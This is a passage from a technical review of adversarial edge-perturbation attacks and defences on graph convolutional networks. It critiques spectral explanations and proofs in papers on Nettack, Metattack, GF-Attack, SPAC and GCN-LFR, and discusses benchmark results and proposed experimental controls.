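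Entezari and colleagues tested whether an attack could change the large singular values. Their artificial attack, LowBlow, takes the change that Nettack makes to the adjacency matrix A and replaces its largest components with those of A. It cut a GCN's accuracy on the Cora-ML targets from 82% to 6%, so a change in the large components can do as much harm as Nettack. However, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* points out that LowBlow produces a dense matrix of fractional weights, which no set of edge edits could create. When Entezari and colleagues kept only edges that preserve the degree distribution, most of the change moved back to the small singular values. They concluded that an unnoticeable attack has to change those small values.

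### Small singular values are middle frequencies

For a symmetric matrix, a singular value is an eigenvalue with its sign removed. If every node has d links, an eigenvalue α of A corresponds to the frequency λ = 1 − α/d, without self-loops:

| Eigenvalue of A | Singular value | Frequency λ |
|---|---|---|
| d | d | 0, the smoothest |
| 0 | 0 | 1, the middle |
| −d | d | 2, the roughest |

The roughest patterns therefore have some of the largest singular values. In the earlier graph with two groups of ten nodes and links only between the groups, the eigenvalues of A are 10, −10 and eighteen zeros. The signal that is +1 on one group and −1 on the other has the highest possible frequency, and its singular value of 10 ties for the largest. If we keep only the two largest singular components, we recover the whole graph, including its highest-frequency component.

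On an irregular graph, there is no exact conversion between the eigenvalues of A and those of N, because A isn't normalized by degree and hubs dominate its large eigenvalues. But by Sylvester's law of inertia, A and N still have the same number of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues, so each zero singular value of A corresponds to a pattern at exactly λ = 1.

Entezari and colleagues mistakenly describe changes in the small singular values as changes in the "high frequency spectrum", and *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* repeats the description. *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks* makes the corresponding mistake about large singular values. It says that a copy of A with only these values keeps the low frequencies, but such a copy can also keep the highest frequencies.

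The same conversion helps interpret measurements of rank, the number of non-zero singular values. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, found that Metattack enlarges the singular values of A and quickly raises its rank. A higher rank means that some patterns are no longer at λ = 1, but it doesn't show how far from 1 they are. An attack that mostly adds edges must also enlarge some singular values, because the squares of all the singular values add up to twice the number of edges.

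Jin and colleagues then removed edges from the attacked graph, and the rank fell faster when they removed the attacker's edges than when they removed original ones. This is closer to a control, but it doesn't compare the attacker's edges with randomly added ones. Randomly added edges would also tend to join different communities, and removing them might lower the rank just as fast.

Computed rank also depends on a numerical cut-off. Huang and colleagues report that under Metattack the rank of A² grows more slowly than the rank of A, and take this as a sign that two-step filters are more robust. But a symmetric matrix and its square always have the same rank, because squaring a non-zero eigenvalue never gives zero. If A² is the ordinary matrix square, the difference can come only from tiny values that the software treats as zero after squaring.

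*Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) extends the original claim to Metattack, stating that both it and Nettack leave the large singular components unperturbed. Entezari and colleagues examined only Nettack and their own variant of it, and the enlargement Jin and colleagues saw under Metattack gives little support to the extension.

### The robust interval

*Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks* starts from a toy graph with eight eigenvalues, in which an attack moved the low frequencies less than the high ones. It also cites a finding by Levie, Huang and colleagues that low-pass filters seem more stable than high-pass ones when edges change at random. If that is right, any extra stability of low frequencies isn't specific to attacks.

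The paper then tries to work out when a low frequency moves less than a high one. It uses N, so low frequencies have μ between 0 and 1 and high frequencies have μ between −1 and 0. Let a be a high-frequency pattern and b a low-frequency one, and suppose an attacker adds or deletes the edge between u and v. Write

$$t = 2a_ua_v-\mu_a(a_u^2+a_v^2)$$

for the first-order change in μ_a when the attacker adds the edge. The theorem applies if neither pattern is zero at both nodes. It states that b's eigenvalue moves less than a's whenever

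$$\max\!\left(0,\frac{2b_ub_v-t}{b_u^2+b_v^2}\right)<\mu_b<\min\!\left(1,\frac{2b_ub_v+t}{b_u^2+b_v^2}\right).$$

This range is the robust interval. Under a companion theorem, the only upper limit is 1 if μ_a is close enough to −1 and (a_u + a_v)² > (b_u − b_v)².

The interval looks like a property of the graph, but it depends on the edge and on both patterns, so every edit gives a new set of intervals. The condition is also less informative than it appears. Multiply the inequalities by b_u² + b_v², rearrange them, and they become

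$$\left|2b_ub_v-\mu_b(b_u^2+b_v^2)\right|<t.$$

The left side is the estimated size of the change in μ_b, and t, if positive, is the size of the change in μ_a. So the condition is the same as the conclusion, that b moves less than a. The theorem adds something only if it can guarantee that the interval isn't empty.

### Why the guarantee fails

The proof gets that guarantee by assuming that the graph has n eigenvectors of length one, at right angles to each other, with no negative entries. No graph with an edge has such a set. If two vectors without negative entries are at right angles, the products of their matching entries add up to zero, so each product is zero and the vectors can't both be non-zero at the same node. With n such vectors and only n nodes, each vector has exactly one non-zero entry. N must then be diagonal, which means the graph has no edges.

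The problem is easy to see on a connected graph. The smoothest pattern is positive at every node, and every other pattern is orthogonal to it, so every other pattern must have both positive and negative values. That includes the high-frequency patterns, which the theorem is about.

The proof uses the assumption to make t positive. If a_u and a_v are nonnegative and μ_a is negative, neither part of t can be negative. The proof needs a positive t to show that the interval's upper end lies above both zero and the lower end. The paper's results for several edits also rely on the assumption, because successive insertions must push μ_a in the same direction. Otherwise, one edit could undo another.

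*Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks* assumes that all n vectors are non-negative. It adapts this from a much weaker assumption in Oono and Suzuki (2019), *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*. Oono and Suzuki study how a GCN's output changes as layers are added, and they assume non-negative vectors only for a subspace of M dimensions. For a GCN, this subspace contains the patterns with μ = 1, and M is the number of separate pieces of the graph. Each piece supplies one vector, positive on its own nodes and zero elsewhere, so the vectors don't overlap. The two separate triangles have two such vectors.

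The triangles also show the guarantee failing. Without self-loops, they have μ = 1 twice and μ = −1/2 four times. Adding an edge between nodes 3 and 4 has these effects:

| Pattern | μ before | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value on both triangles | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite values on the two triangles | 1 | −0.333 | −0.205 |
| Nodes 3 and 4 stand out, same sign | −1/2 | +0.500 | +0.333 |
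| Nodes 3 and 4 stand out, opposite signs | −1/2 | −0.167 | −0.129 |
| Two patterns that are zero at nodes 3 and 4 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Let b be the topic signal, with opposite values on the two triangles, and let a be the high-frequency pattern with opposite signs at nodes 3 and 4. Then t is −1/6, and the robust interval would have to lie above 0 and below −2, which is impossible. The topic signal does move further than this high-frequency pattern. If a is instead the high-frequency pattern with the same sign at both nodes, the topic signal moves less than a. The comparison therefore depends on which high-frequency pattern we choose, even for one edge on a tiny graph.

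Replacing t with its absolute value would make the inequality a correct way to compare the two first-order estimates, but the inequality would no longer guarantee that any low frequency is robust. Even under the original assumption, the proof shows only that the interval contains some numbers between 0 and 1, which may not include any of the graph's eigenvalues.

The first-order formula still holds because its derivation doesn't use the signs of the eigenvectors. The paper's measurements are also unaffected, since they don't depend on the proof.

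### The check on 40 nodes

The paper tested its interval on 40 target nodes in each of five datasets: Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed, a co-authorship network and a network of products that people buy together. It picked the nodes in the same way as Zügner and colleagues did for Nettack. After Nettack changed a single edge, an average of about 40% of the eigenvalues in the lowest quarter of the frequencies fell inside the interval.

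So most of the lowest frequencies fell outside the theorem's robust range. This fits the title's claim that not all low frequencies are robust, but it doesn't show how they compare with high ones. If low and high frequencies moved by similar amounts, a low one would move less in about half of all comparisons. The interval is also empty whenever t is negative, which would push the expected share below half. A result of 40% could arise even if low frequencies were no more robust than high ones.

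A more useful test would compare the actual changes instead of using the interval. The description of the check doesn't specify which high-frequency patterns set the interval or mention any random edits. The paper also reports that a larger share of the multipliers learned by its defence, GCN-LFR, fell inside the interval. But these multipliers are settings of a trained filter rather than eigenvalues of the graph, so their position doesn't show how an edit moves the spectrum.

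### Metattack and the middle frequencies

Huang and colleagues compared the eigenvalues of Cora and Citeseer before and after Metattack, and found that those in the middle changed least. Random insertions should have the same effect on average. Since Metattack mostly inserts edges, the result may have little to do with which edges it chooses, and only a control with random edits could show whether that choice matters.

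They also offer a proof that uses the first-order formula without assuming non-negative eigenvectors. They average the estimated change over the graph's edges and conclude that the average is closest to zero for middle frequencies. But that average is exactly zero at every frequency because, as explained above, changing all the edge weights by the same percentage leaves N unchanged. They get a different answer because they average the squared terms over edges but the products over nodes. Even a correct average of signed changes could be misleading, since large rises and falls would cancel.

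The measurement can be right even though the proof is wrong, and it needn't contradict what Entezari and colleagues saw. A singular value near zero can change very little in absolute terms and still shift a lot on a log axis. The two groups also studied different attacks and matrices. These plots alone don't show that attacks disturb one part of the spectrum more than the rest.

### Stronger attacks and heterophilous graphs

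An adaptive attack can change which part of the spectrum is disturbed. Nettack does badly against SVD-GCN because it makes edits that the defence discards along with the small singular components. The adaptive attack in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* gives a high weight to candidate edges that line up with the large entries of A's main eigenvectors. Edits chosen this way mostly survive the truncation, so they change the large components that Nettack seemed to leave unchanged.

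The small-singular-value pattern therefore does not hold for all attacks. It might still hold for attacks that preserve the degree distribution, which are the ones Entezari and colleagues made their claim about, because the adaptive attack limits only the number of edits. Nettack's rule against shifting the degree distribution may partly explain its pattern.

For heterophilous graphs, where edges often join nodes of different classes, the available results measure accuracy. *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks* reports that Metattack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 49.6% to 39.5% on Chameleon and from 47.8% to 43.4% on Wisconsin. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 27.8% to 25.4% on Film, a network of actors, after Metattack changed 25% of its edges. Neither paper shows how the eigenvalues of these graphs changed.

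The estimate for random insertions doesn't use class labels, so it should carry over to graphs where edges often link nodes of different classes. An attack's choices may not carry over, because adding more of these links need not do harm there. Huang and colleagues' mid-pass filter did better on Film, where its accuracy fell only from 34.3% to 33.2%. But this is weak evidence that the middle frequencies were safe there, because the setting they chose for Film turns the filter into a low-pass one.

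## How to test attacks that aim at the spectrum

One can test whether changed frequencies cause the errors by choosing edits only for the damage they do to the spectrum, without using the labels, and then counting the errors. This is more direct than looking at the spectrum after an attack, which can't show what caused the errors. If disturbing the filter misleads the network, these edits should do more harm than other edits with the same budget. Two attacks, GF-Attack and SPAC, choose edits this way, and both do more harm than random edits. It is harder to show that the spectral damage is the reason, since the edges they pick may also differ from random ones in other ways.

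### GF-Attack

Chang, Rong and colleagues (2020), in *A Restricted Black-Box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models*, wanted an attack that needs only the graph and the features, not the network's weights, predictions or labels. They start from the observation that node representations often have low rank, so a few patterns account for most of them. GF-Attack looks for edits that strengthen the remaining patterns. For a network with K layers, it tries to increase

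$$\sum_{i>T} r_i^2\,w_i,\qquad r_i=(1+\mu_i)^K .$$

The sum leaves out the T patterns that the filter passes most strongly. For each remaining pattern, μ_i is the eigenvalue of N (without self-loops) after the edit, r_i is the filter's response, and w_i measures how much of the pattern the features contain. The filter here is I + N, which Kipf and Welling had before they added self-loops, rather than S.

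In practice the attack maximises an upper bound on this sum, (Σr_i²)(Σw_i). It scores every edge that it could add to or delete from the target node, using the first-order formula to estimate the new eigenvalues, and makes the flips with the highest scores. In the experiments, the sums cover the 128 patterns with the smallest μ, which are the roughest.

With one edit per target, GF-Attack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by 7.1 points, from 80.2%. Random edits lowered it by 1.9 points, and RL-S2V, which learns its edits by reinforcement learning, lowered it by 5.2. GF-Attack also did best against the GCN on Citeseer and Pubmed. Against DeepWalk, Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack did slightly better on Cora and Citeseer. The comparison leaves out Nettack, which uses labels.

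The results are more convincing than the derivation, because the original sum and its upper bound can rank edits differently. Suppose two patterns have w equal to 1 and 100. One edit gives them squared responses of 0.04 and 0.01, and another gives 0.01 and 0.02. The original sum, which multiplies each squared response by w, is larger for the second edit (2.01 against 1.04). But the upper bound is larger for the first, because its squared responses add up to 0.05 rather than 0.03. In a 2021 extension, Chang and colleagues argue that the sum and its bound rise and fall together. This is guaranteed only when all the responses move in the same direction, and changing one edge can raise some while lowering others.

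The bound also makes the features irrelevant to the ranking of candidate edges. The extension calculates w_i from the clean graph's eigenvectors, so Σw_i is the same for every edge. This is awkward, because Chang and colleagues criticise an earlier attack for ignoring the features.

I + N also filters differently from a real GCN. Suppose every node has four links and an edit moves a rough pattern's eigenvalue μ from −1 to −0.9. Two layers of I + N then pass 1% of the pattern instead of none, which raises GF-Attack's score. With self-loops, however, the eigenvalues become −0.6 and −0.52, so a two-layer GCN passes 27% of the pattern instead of 36%. The edit that raises the score would therefore make the GCN suppress the rough pattern more. GF-Attack probably succeeds against GCNs for a different reason from the one in the derivation.

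Degree is one candidate, because the correct first-order estimate divides each pattern's values by the square root of the degree. Links to poorly connected nodes therefore tend to score high, and such links do more harm to a GCN anyway. The comparison's degree baseline scores an edge by the sum of its endpoints' degrees, so it appears to pick hubs. A baseline that linked the target to random low-degree nodes would have been a harder test.

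An attacker doesn't need to know how many layers the target network has. For the rough patterns, 1 + μ is below 1, so the score for a large K is a lower bound on the score for any smaller K. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend a fairly large K. In the original tests on Citeseer against networks with two to five layers, K = 5 worked best in most cases.

### How SPAC searches for edits

SPAC, the attack by Lin and colleagues, maximises the spectral distance itself:

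$$\max\ D=\Big(\sum_k(\lambda_k'-\lambda_k)^2\Big)^{1/2}\quad\text{with at most }\epsilon m\text{ edge flips.}$$

Here m is the number of edges and ε is the budget, so a 5% budget on Cora allows 263 edge flips. The Laplacian has no self-loops. SPAC alone uses no features, labels or weights.

There are far too many sets of 263 flips to try them all. SPAC therefore replaces each yes-or-no flip with a number Δ_uv between 0 and 1. A value of 0.3 adds an edge of weight 0.3 if u and v have no edge, or cuts an existing edge's weight to 0.7. The eigenvalues now change smoothly with Δ, so the attacker can follow the gradient of D. Lin and colleagues derive the gradient with the chain rule. If we collect the terms for one pair of nodes, the first-order formula for an added edge reappears inside it:

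$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial\Delta_{uv}}=C_{uv}\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k'-\lambda_k}{D}\Big[(a_{ku}-a_{kv})^2-\lambda_k'(a_{ku}^2+a_{kv}^2)\Big].$$

C_uv is 1 if the edge is absent and −1 if it exists. The values a_ku are the entries of the current graph's k-th eigenvector, each divided by the square root of its node's current degree. The bracketed term estimates how fast λ_k rises as the edge gains weight.

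The fraction in front of the bracket is positive for eigenvalues that have already risen and negative for those that have fallen, so each step pushes an eigenvalue further in the direction it has already moved. Before any change, the fraction is 0/0, so the search has to start from a graph that already differs slightly from the original. A different starting graph could lead to different edits.

SPAC takes 100 gradient steps, bringing Δ back within the budget after each one, and then flips each pair u, v with probability Δ_uv. Because its objective uses only eigenvalues, it does not favor edits like the rewiring of the two pairs, which erases the classes but has a spectral distance of zero.

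Every step requires computing a full set of eigenvalues and eigenvectors, which takes on the order of n³ operations. A faster version, SPAC-approx, tracks only the 128 lowest and 64 highest frequencies and estimates their changes between exact recalculations. On Cora, this cuts the running time from 213 to 75 seconds.

The estimate in the paper appears to contain a mistake:

$$\Delta\lambda\approx u^\top\big(\Delta L-\lambda\,\mathrm{diag}(\Delta L\,\mathbf 1)\big)u .$$

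The second term contains the changes in the Laplacian's row sums. A similar term belongs in the formula for the adjacency matrix, whose row sums are the degrees. But this Laplacian is already normalised, so the correct first-order estimate is just uᵀΔLu. For example, when an edge joins the two triangles, without self-loops, the frequency of the pattern in which nodes 3 and 4 stand out with the same sign falls by 0.333. uᵀΔLu gives a fall of 0.345, while the printed formula gives 0.241. SPAC-approx still did nearly as well as SPAC in most tests, so if the code contains the same mistake, it seems to matter little for choosing edges.

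### SPAC's results when the network is already trained

Lin and colleagues attacked a two-layer GCN on Cora, Citeseer, PolBlogs and BlogCatalog, a social network with 5,196 nodes. They kept the usual setup, with 1,000 test nodes. These are the misclassification rates in evasion at a 5% budget:

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | BlogCatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 29.5% | 12.8% | 27.6% |
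| Random edits | 18.9% | 30.1% | 15.3% | 28.0% |
| DICE | 20.5% | 30.8% | 20.2% | 32.9% |
| GF-Attack | 19.8% | 31.1% | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| SPAC | 22.0% | 31.4% | 21.2% | 35.4% |
| PGD-CE | 23.7% | 34.9% | 16.7% | 44.1% |
| PGD-CE with spectral distance | 25.5% | 35.2% | 18.8% | 45.8% |

DICE deletes random edges within classes and adds random edges between them. It began as a way to hide communities in a social network, and it uses neither the graph convolutional network's weights nor the graph's spectrum. PGD-CE searches the same way as SPAC, but it maximises the trained network's loss on the test nodes.

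SPAC did more harm than DICE on all four graphs, even though SPAC uses no labels and DICE has access to all of them. This is the best evidence for the spectral explanation in these experiments. The margins are small, between 0.6 and 2.5 points. On Cora the difference is 15 papers out of 1,000, and the results include no measure of variation between runs. A single error rate near 20%, measured on 1,000 randomly chosen test nodes, has a standard error of about 1.3 points, although testing both attacks on the same nodes probably reduces the error in their difference.

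PGD-CE, the loss-driven attack, beat SPAC on three of the graphs, which shows that spectral distance by itself is a poor guide to the most harmful edits. This doesn't refute the spectral explanation, since PGD-CE also changes the filter and can choose the changes that matter for the labels.

PolBlogs is the exception. SPAC alone reached 21.2% there, ahead of PGD-CE at 16.7% and even the combined attack at 18.8%. But PGD-CE was a weak baseline on this graph, where it barely beat random edits and did worse than DICE. PGD-C&W, another loss-driven attack, targets the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, and it reached 21.6%, slightly more than SPAC.

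### SPAC's results when the network trains on the edited graph

The same budget gave these rates in the poisoning tests:

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | BlogCatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 18.9% | 30.9% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
| DICE | 20.7% | 31.0% | 24.6% | 30.6% |
| SPAC | 22.2% | 33.8% | 23.4% | 47.8% |
| Max-Min | 24.0% | 35.9% | 16.7% | 48.9% |
| Meta-Train | 29.0% | 39.2% | 27.4% | 36.0% |
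| Meta-Train with spectral distance | 28.5% | 41.2% | 29.8% | 37.7% |
| Meta-Self | 42.7% | 49.9% | 47.8% | 59.0% |
| Meta-Self with spectral distance | 48.9% | 50.8% | 47.2% | 59.9% |

Max-Min alternates between editing the graph and retraining a surrogate model. Meta-Train and Meta-Self are versions of Metattack. Meta-Train maximises the loss on the labelled nodes, while Meta-Self uses predicted labels for the unlabelled nodes.

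Lin and colleagues trained the GCN on the edited graph but tested it on the clean graph, so the filter was undamaged at test time and any extra errors came from the weights. These results support the idea that spectral edits can lead training to bad weights, but they can't show that a disturbed filter directly causes nodes to be misclassified.

SPAC alone again beat some loss-driven attacks. It reached 47.8% on BlogCatalog, against 36.0% for Meta-Train, and 23.4% on PolBlogs, against 16.7% for Max-Min. The PolBlogs comparison needs some caution because Max-Min's rates there, 16.7% without the spectral term and 18.8% with it, are identical to those of PGD-CE in the evasion tests, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. DICE also did better than SPAC on PolBlogs.

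Lin and colleagues added spectral distance to five loss-driven attacks and tested them on the four graphs. The addition raised the error rate in 18 of the 20 comparisons, typically by about 1.5 points. The exceptions were Meta-Train on Cora and Meta-Self on PolBlogs. Meta-Self's error rate rose by 6.2 points on Cora, which is unusual, since it changed by less than a point on each of the other graphs.

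The combined attacks maximise the loss plus β times the spectral distance. Lin and colleagues set β to about 1,000 times the density of each graph, which gives 1.4 for Cora, 0.8 for Citeseer, 15 for PolBlogs and 13 for BlogCatalog. They found this rule by experiment, and the attacks without the spectral term had no matching setting to adjust, so the combined attacks had some advantage. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because varying β changed the results little for the combined version of PGD-CE.

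SPAC does not control the eigenvectors, a limitation that Lin and colleagues name, so it is an incomplete test of filter damage. An attack could instead maximise the change in S²X, which also depends on the eigenvectors. Kohli and Sikdar's attack, PEANUT, does something similar. It searches, without using gradients, for the perturbation that changes the network's output most. It affected networks that predict a number for a whole graph much more than networks that predict a class. This is expected, because any shift in the output changes a predicted number, but many shifts leave a predicted class unchanged.

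### More edges between classes

Lin and colleagues also compared the edits made by PGD-CE and its combined version on Cora with a 40% budget. The combined attack inserted more edges between classes than PGD-CE did and removed fewer of them. Its higher error rate may therefore come from the additional false links, regardless of their effect on the spectrum.

A preference for insertions could by itself produce this difference. If Cora's seven topics were equal in size, about six out of seven randomly inserted edges would join papers on different topics. An attack that uses more of its budget on insertions would then add more of these misleading edges, even if it chose edges at random.

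SPAC alone seems to behave similarly. On an artificial graph of points joined to their near neighbours, it added edges between clusters and removed edges within them. When clusters match classes, this is much like DICE with classes guessed from the graph. But DICE with guessed classes should do worse than DICE with the true ones, and SPAC did better in seven of the eight comparisons. DICE is handicapped by using part of its budget on deletions and by ignoring degree, so the comparison doesn't settle whether SPAC is more than a version of DICE with guessed classes.

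The combined attack left the low eigenvalues lower and the high ones higher than PGD-CE did, which is also hard to explain simply. More edges between groups should raise the lowest eigenvalues, because the smooth patterns that separate the groups then change across more edges. Without self-loops, the eigenvalues sum to the number of nodes as long as every node keeps an edge, so raising some must lower others, but this doesn't explain why the low ones should fall.

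### A control for class and degree

To test whether the spectrum matters, an experimenter could compare SPAC's edits with others that match them in class and degree. Suppose SPAC links genetics paper g₁ to robotics paper r₁, and g₂ to r₂. The control would link g₁ to r₂ and g₂ to r₁, provided those edges don't already exist. It adds the same number of edges between the same classes and leaves each node with the same degree as SPAC's edits would, but it will usually change the eigenvalues by a different amount. For deletions, the control could remove random edges that join the same classes as the edges SPAC deletes and have endpoints of similar degree to theirs.

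The experimenter would make many random control sets of such edits and test each on the same network. If SPAC's edits caused about as many errors as a typical control set, class and degree would be enough to explain the harm. If they caused more errors than nearly all the control sets, something else about the edges would matter.

The effect may not come from the spectrum. Papers on one topic can use quite different words, so SPAC's edges might also join papers with more dissimilar features. It would help to record both the feature difference and the spectral distance for every control set. If the spectral explanation is right, sets with larger spectral distances should cause more errors even when their feature differences are similar.

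The combined attacks need another control. The experimenter could replace the spectral term in PGD-CE with a bonus for inserting edges between classes, and adjust the bonus until the number of such edges matched the number in the combined attack. If the error rate on Cora still rose from 23.7% to about 25.5%, the spectral term would have added nothing beyond those extra edges. Lin and colleagues ran neither control.

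### Spectral Edge Attack

Wang (2025), in *SEA*, uses "spectral" in a different sense. The method differs between versions of the paper. In the first, from December 2025, Wang trains a GCN on Citeseer and builds a second graph that joins each paper to the 20 papers with the most similar hidden representations. The attack then looks for patterns v that make this ratio large:

$$\frac{v^\top L_X\,v}{v^\top L_Y\,v}.$$

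L_X is the Laplacian of the citation graph, and L_Y is the Laplacian of the second graph. A pattern with a large ratio varies sharply between papers linked by a citation but little between papers that the network treats as similar. The 16 patterns with the largest ratios, weighted by the square roots of those ratios, give each paper 16 coordinates. An edge's score is the squared distance between its two papers in these coordinates. One attack deletes the edges with the lowest scores, and another inserts edges with high scores.

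These scores depend on what the network has learned, so they already contain information about the classes. The insertion attack also uses the true classes directly, adding edges only between papers whose classes differ. There is no control that inserts random edges between classes, so the attack's results can't show that the score helps.

The deletion attack does have a random control. After the attack removed 5% of the edges, accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 67.9% after random deletions. At 30%, the figures were 65.5% and 67.1%. But accuracy under random deletion rose from 67.2% with 15% of the edges removed to 67.9% with 20% removed, so chance seems to move these figures by nearly as much as the gap between the two methods.

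The baseline accuracy is also doubtful. Wang reports a clean accuracy of 70.0%, the highest reached in training, but counts only 682 correctly classified test papers. The standard split has 1,000 test papers, so the network under attack may have started at 68.2%. If so, randomly deleting 5% of the edges lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points instead of 2.1, which is more believable. The largest insertion attack, with 682 edges, lowered it by 1.5 points instead of 3.3.

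### Fair comparison and the 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues' May 2026 benchmark shows how much such details matter. They tested seven attacks on single nodes under common rules, in more than 453,000 training runs, but did not include GF-Attack, SPAC or DICE.

The attacks' success depended heavily on the choice of target nodes. Most earlier studies copied Nettack's selection, which considers the network's confidence but not the nodes' degree. Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets per run: ten with the highest degree, ten with the lowest, ten classified most confidently, ten classified least confidently and ten chosen at random. Including degree lowered the attacks' success by 9.8 points on average. On Cora, the three strongest attacks fooled networks on 88% of the targets that had one link, but on only 31% of those that had ten.

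They also tuned every victim and surrogate on validation data, as someone deploying a network would. Skipping this step changed the success rates by 5.2 points on average and by up to 19. Both figures are larger than the typical gain from SPAC's spectral term. To measure chance variation, they used five random splits of the data and trained three times on each.

After a single evasion edit, an undefended GCN misclassified these shares of the targets on Cora and on Squirrel, a heterophilous network of Wikipedia pages:

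| Attack | Cora | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 69.9% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 1.9% |
| PGD | 29.3% | 47.7% |
| GOttack | 28.5% | 13.3% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 62.4% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 52.0% |
| L¹D-RND | 13.2% | 24.9% |

The first six attacks are close together on Cora, and each varies by about four points between runs, so their exact order there means little. Across all three homophilous graphs, four types of network and budgets of one to five edits, Nettack ranked first and FGA, a simple gradient attack, second. On the heterophilous graphs, FGA ranked first and Nettack second-last. On a citation network with 169,343 papers, only three attacks finished within the 120-hour limit. The strongest was SGA, which searches only a small part of the graph around the target.

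A spectral attack that does well on Cora might therefore rank quite differently on other datasets. We also can't place SPAC in this table from its published results. Its 22.0% on Cora is the error rate after about 263 edits over all test nodes, including those the network already misclassified before the attack. Nettack's 29.6% covers only selected nodes that the network had classified correctly, with one edit per node.

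Ngo and colleagues also call for tests on defended networks. GNNGuard defends a network by giving less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes. With this defence in place, each attack fooled the network on between 6.3% and 8.4% of the Cora targets using one evasion edit. The attacks' success rates, which differed widely on an undefended GCN, were now nearly the same.

L¹D-RND, the last attack in the table, is a deliberately simple baseline. It either links the target to the best-connected node in a random sample or deletes a link to a neighbour chosen by its features. It was weak against ordinary networks on homophilous graphs, but it had the highest success rate against defended networks in 19 of 45 evasion settings. It is probably too easy for a spectral attack on a GCN to beat, because S gives well-connected neighbours little weight. Random links to low-degree nodes of other classes would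 be a tougher baseline.

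## How to test the explanation by changing the filter

If a disturbed filter causes the errors, then replacing the filter should change how many errors an attack can cause. Several defences replace or reshape the filter, so their results help test the explanation. But a defence can also work by removing false edges or by making the network rely more on each node's own features, and either could help even if the spectral explanation were wrong.

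### Keeping only the strongest patterns

Entezari and colleagues had seen Nettack change mainly the small singular values of the adjacency matrix A, so they built a defence, SVD-GCN (or GCN-SVD), that discards those values. It takes the attacked graph's A, before adding self-loops or dividing by degree, and computes the singular value decomposition A = UΣVᵀ. This writes A as a sum of patterns, each weighted by a singular value. The defence keeps the r patterns with the largest values:

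$$A_r = U_r\,\Sigma_r\,V_r^\top .$$

The network then adds self-loops to A_r, normalises it and trains as usual. Most entries of A_r are fractions, some of them negative, and nearly every pair of nodes has a weighted link.

A graph of two fully connected groups of ten nodes, with one false edge between them, has 9.11, 8.91 and 1.91 as its three largest singular values. With r = 2, the defence works well: the false edge's weight drops from 1 to 0.17, while the true edges keep about 0.90. With r = 3, the false edge's weight is 1.05, because the third pattern is large only at the two ends of that edge.

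The two joined triangles are a harder case. Their second and third singular values are both √3, so a cut at r = 2 would choose between them arbitrarily. With r = 3, the false edge gets a weight of 1.10 and the true edge between nodes 1 and 2 gets only 0.55. In small or sparse groups, a false edge can produce as strong a pattern as the group itself.

Truncation also removes much of the true graph. *GARNET* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that defenders usually keep only about 50 patterns because computing more takes a lot of computation, and that accuracy on the clean Cora graph rises considerably as r grows. Its defence uses the leading patterns as coordinates, links each node to its nearest neighbours in those coordinates and prunes the resulting graph. This defence still depends on attacks leaving the leading patterns almost unchanged.

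### GCN-LFR: two networks with shared weights

GCN-LFR, the defence in *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks*, trains a GCN alongside a second network that has the same weight matrices. The second network replaces S with

$$U_{\text{low}}\,F\,U_{\text{low}}^\top ,$$

where the columns of U_low are the k lowest-frequency eigenvectors of the attacked graph, and F is a diagonal matrix with one learned multiplier for each. The paper's robust-interval theorem motivated this design, but a defender can't compute the interval without knowing the attack, so training has to find the multipliers. At each step, a random draw decides which network's loss to reduce. After training, the defender discards the second network and predicts with the GCN alone.

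GCN-LFR therefore changes only the GCN's weights. When predicting, the GCN still multiplies by the attacked graph's propagation matrix, so its filter is unchanged. Any gain is evidence about how poisoning corrupts training, not about whether a different filter resists edits.

The paper tested the defences against Nettack with a single edge edit per target. The network had classified every target correctly before the attack. These are the shares it still classified correctly afterwards:

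| Defence | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.350 | 0.425 | 0.450 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 0.675 | 0.625 | 0.550 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.700 | 0.825 | 0.600 |
| GNNGuard | 0.775 | 0.725 | 0.775 |
| GCN-LFR | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.825 |

Each of the 40 targets accounts for 0.025 of the score, so GCN-LFR leads GNNGuard by one target on Cora and trails SVD-GCN by two on Citeseer. GNNGuard and GCN-Jaccard, which deletes links between nodes with few features in common, don't use the spectrum. Since GNNGuard recovers nearly as much as GCN-LFR, the results don't show that a defence needs to work with frequencies.

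An ablation on Cora is more informative. One variant of GCN-LFR replaces the learned multipliers with the low-frequency eigenvalues themselves. The attack here is Metattack, aimed at overall accuracy:

| Network | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 0.830 | 0.771 |
| GCN-LFR with fixed eigenvalues | 0.779 | 0.726 |
| GCN-LFR with learned multipliers | 0.824 | 0.791 |

The variant with fixed eigenvalues does worse than a plain GCN both with and without the attack, on this dataset and the other four. If low frequencies protected the network simply by being stable, this variant should have helped, but its accuracy falls by 5.3 points under attack, almost as much as the plain GCN's 5.9. The benefit seems to come from learning the multipliers, and low frequencies may not be essential to it. A control with k randomly chosen eigenvectors and learned multipliers would show whether they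 are.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In the paper's main comparison, the plain GCN scores 0.701 on Cora under Metattack and GCN-LFR scores 0.777, a gain of 7.6 points. In the ablation, the plain GCN scores 0.771 and the gain is only 2.0 points. In the ablation on a network of products, GCN-LFR is more accurate under attack (0.943) than on the clean graph (0.928), which may be a misprint.

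### Attacks designed for the defence

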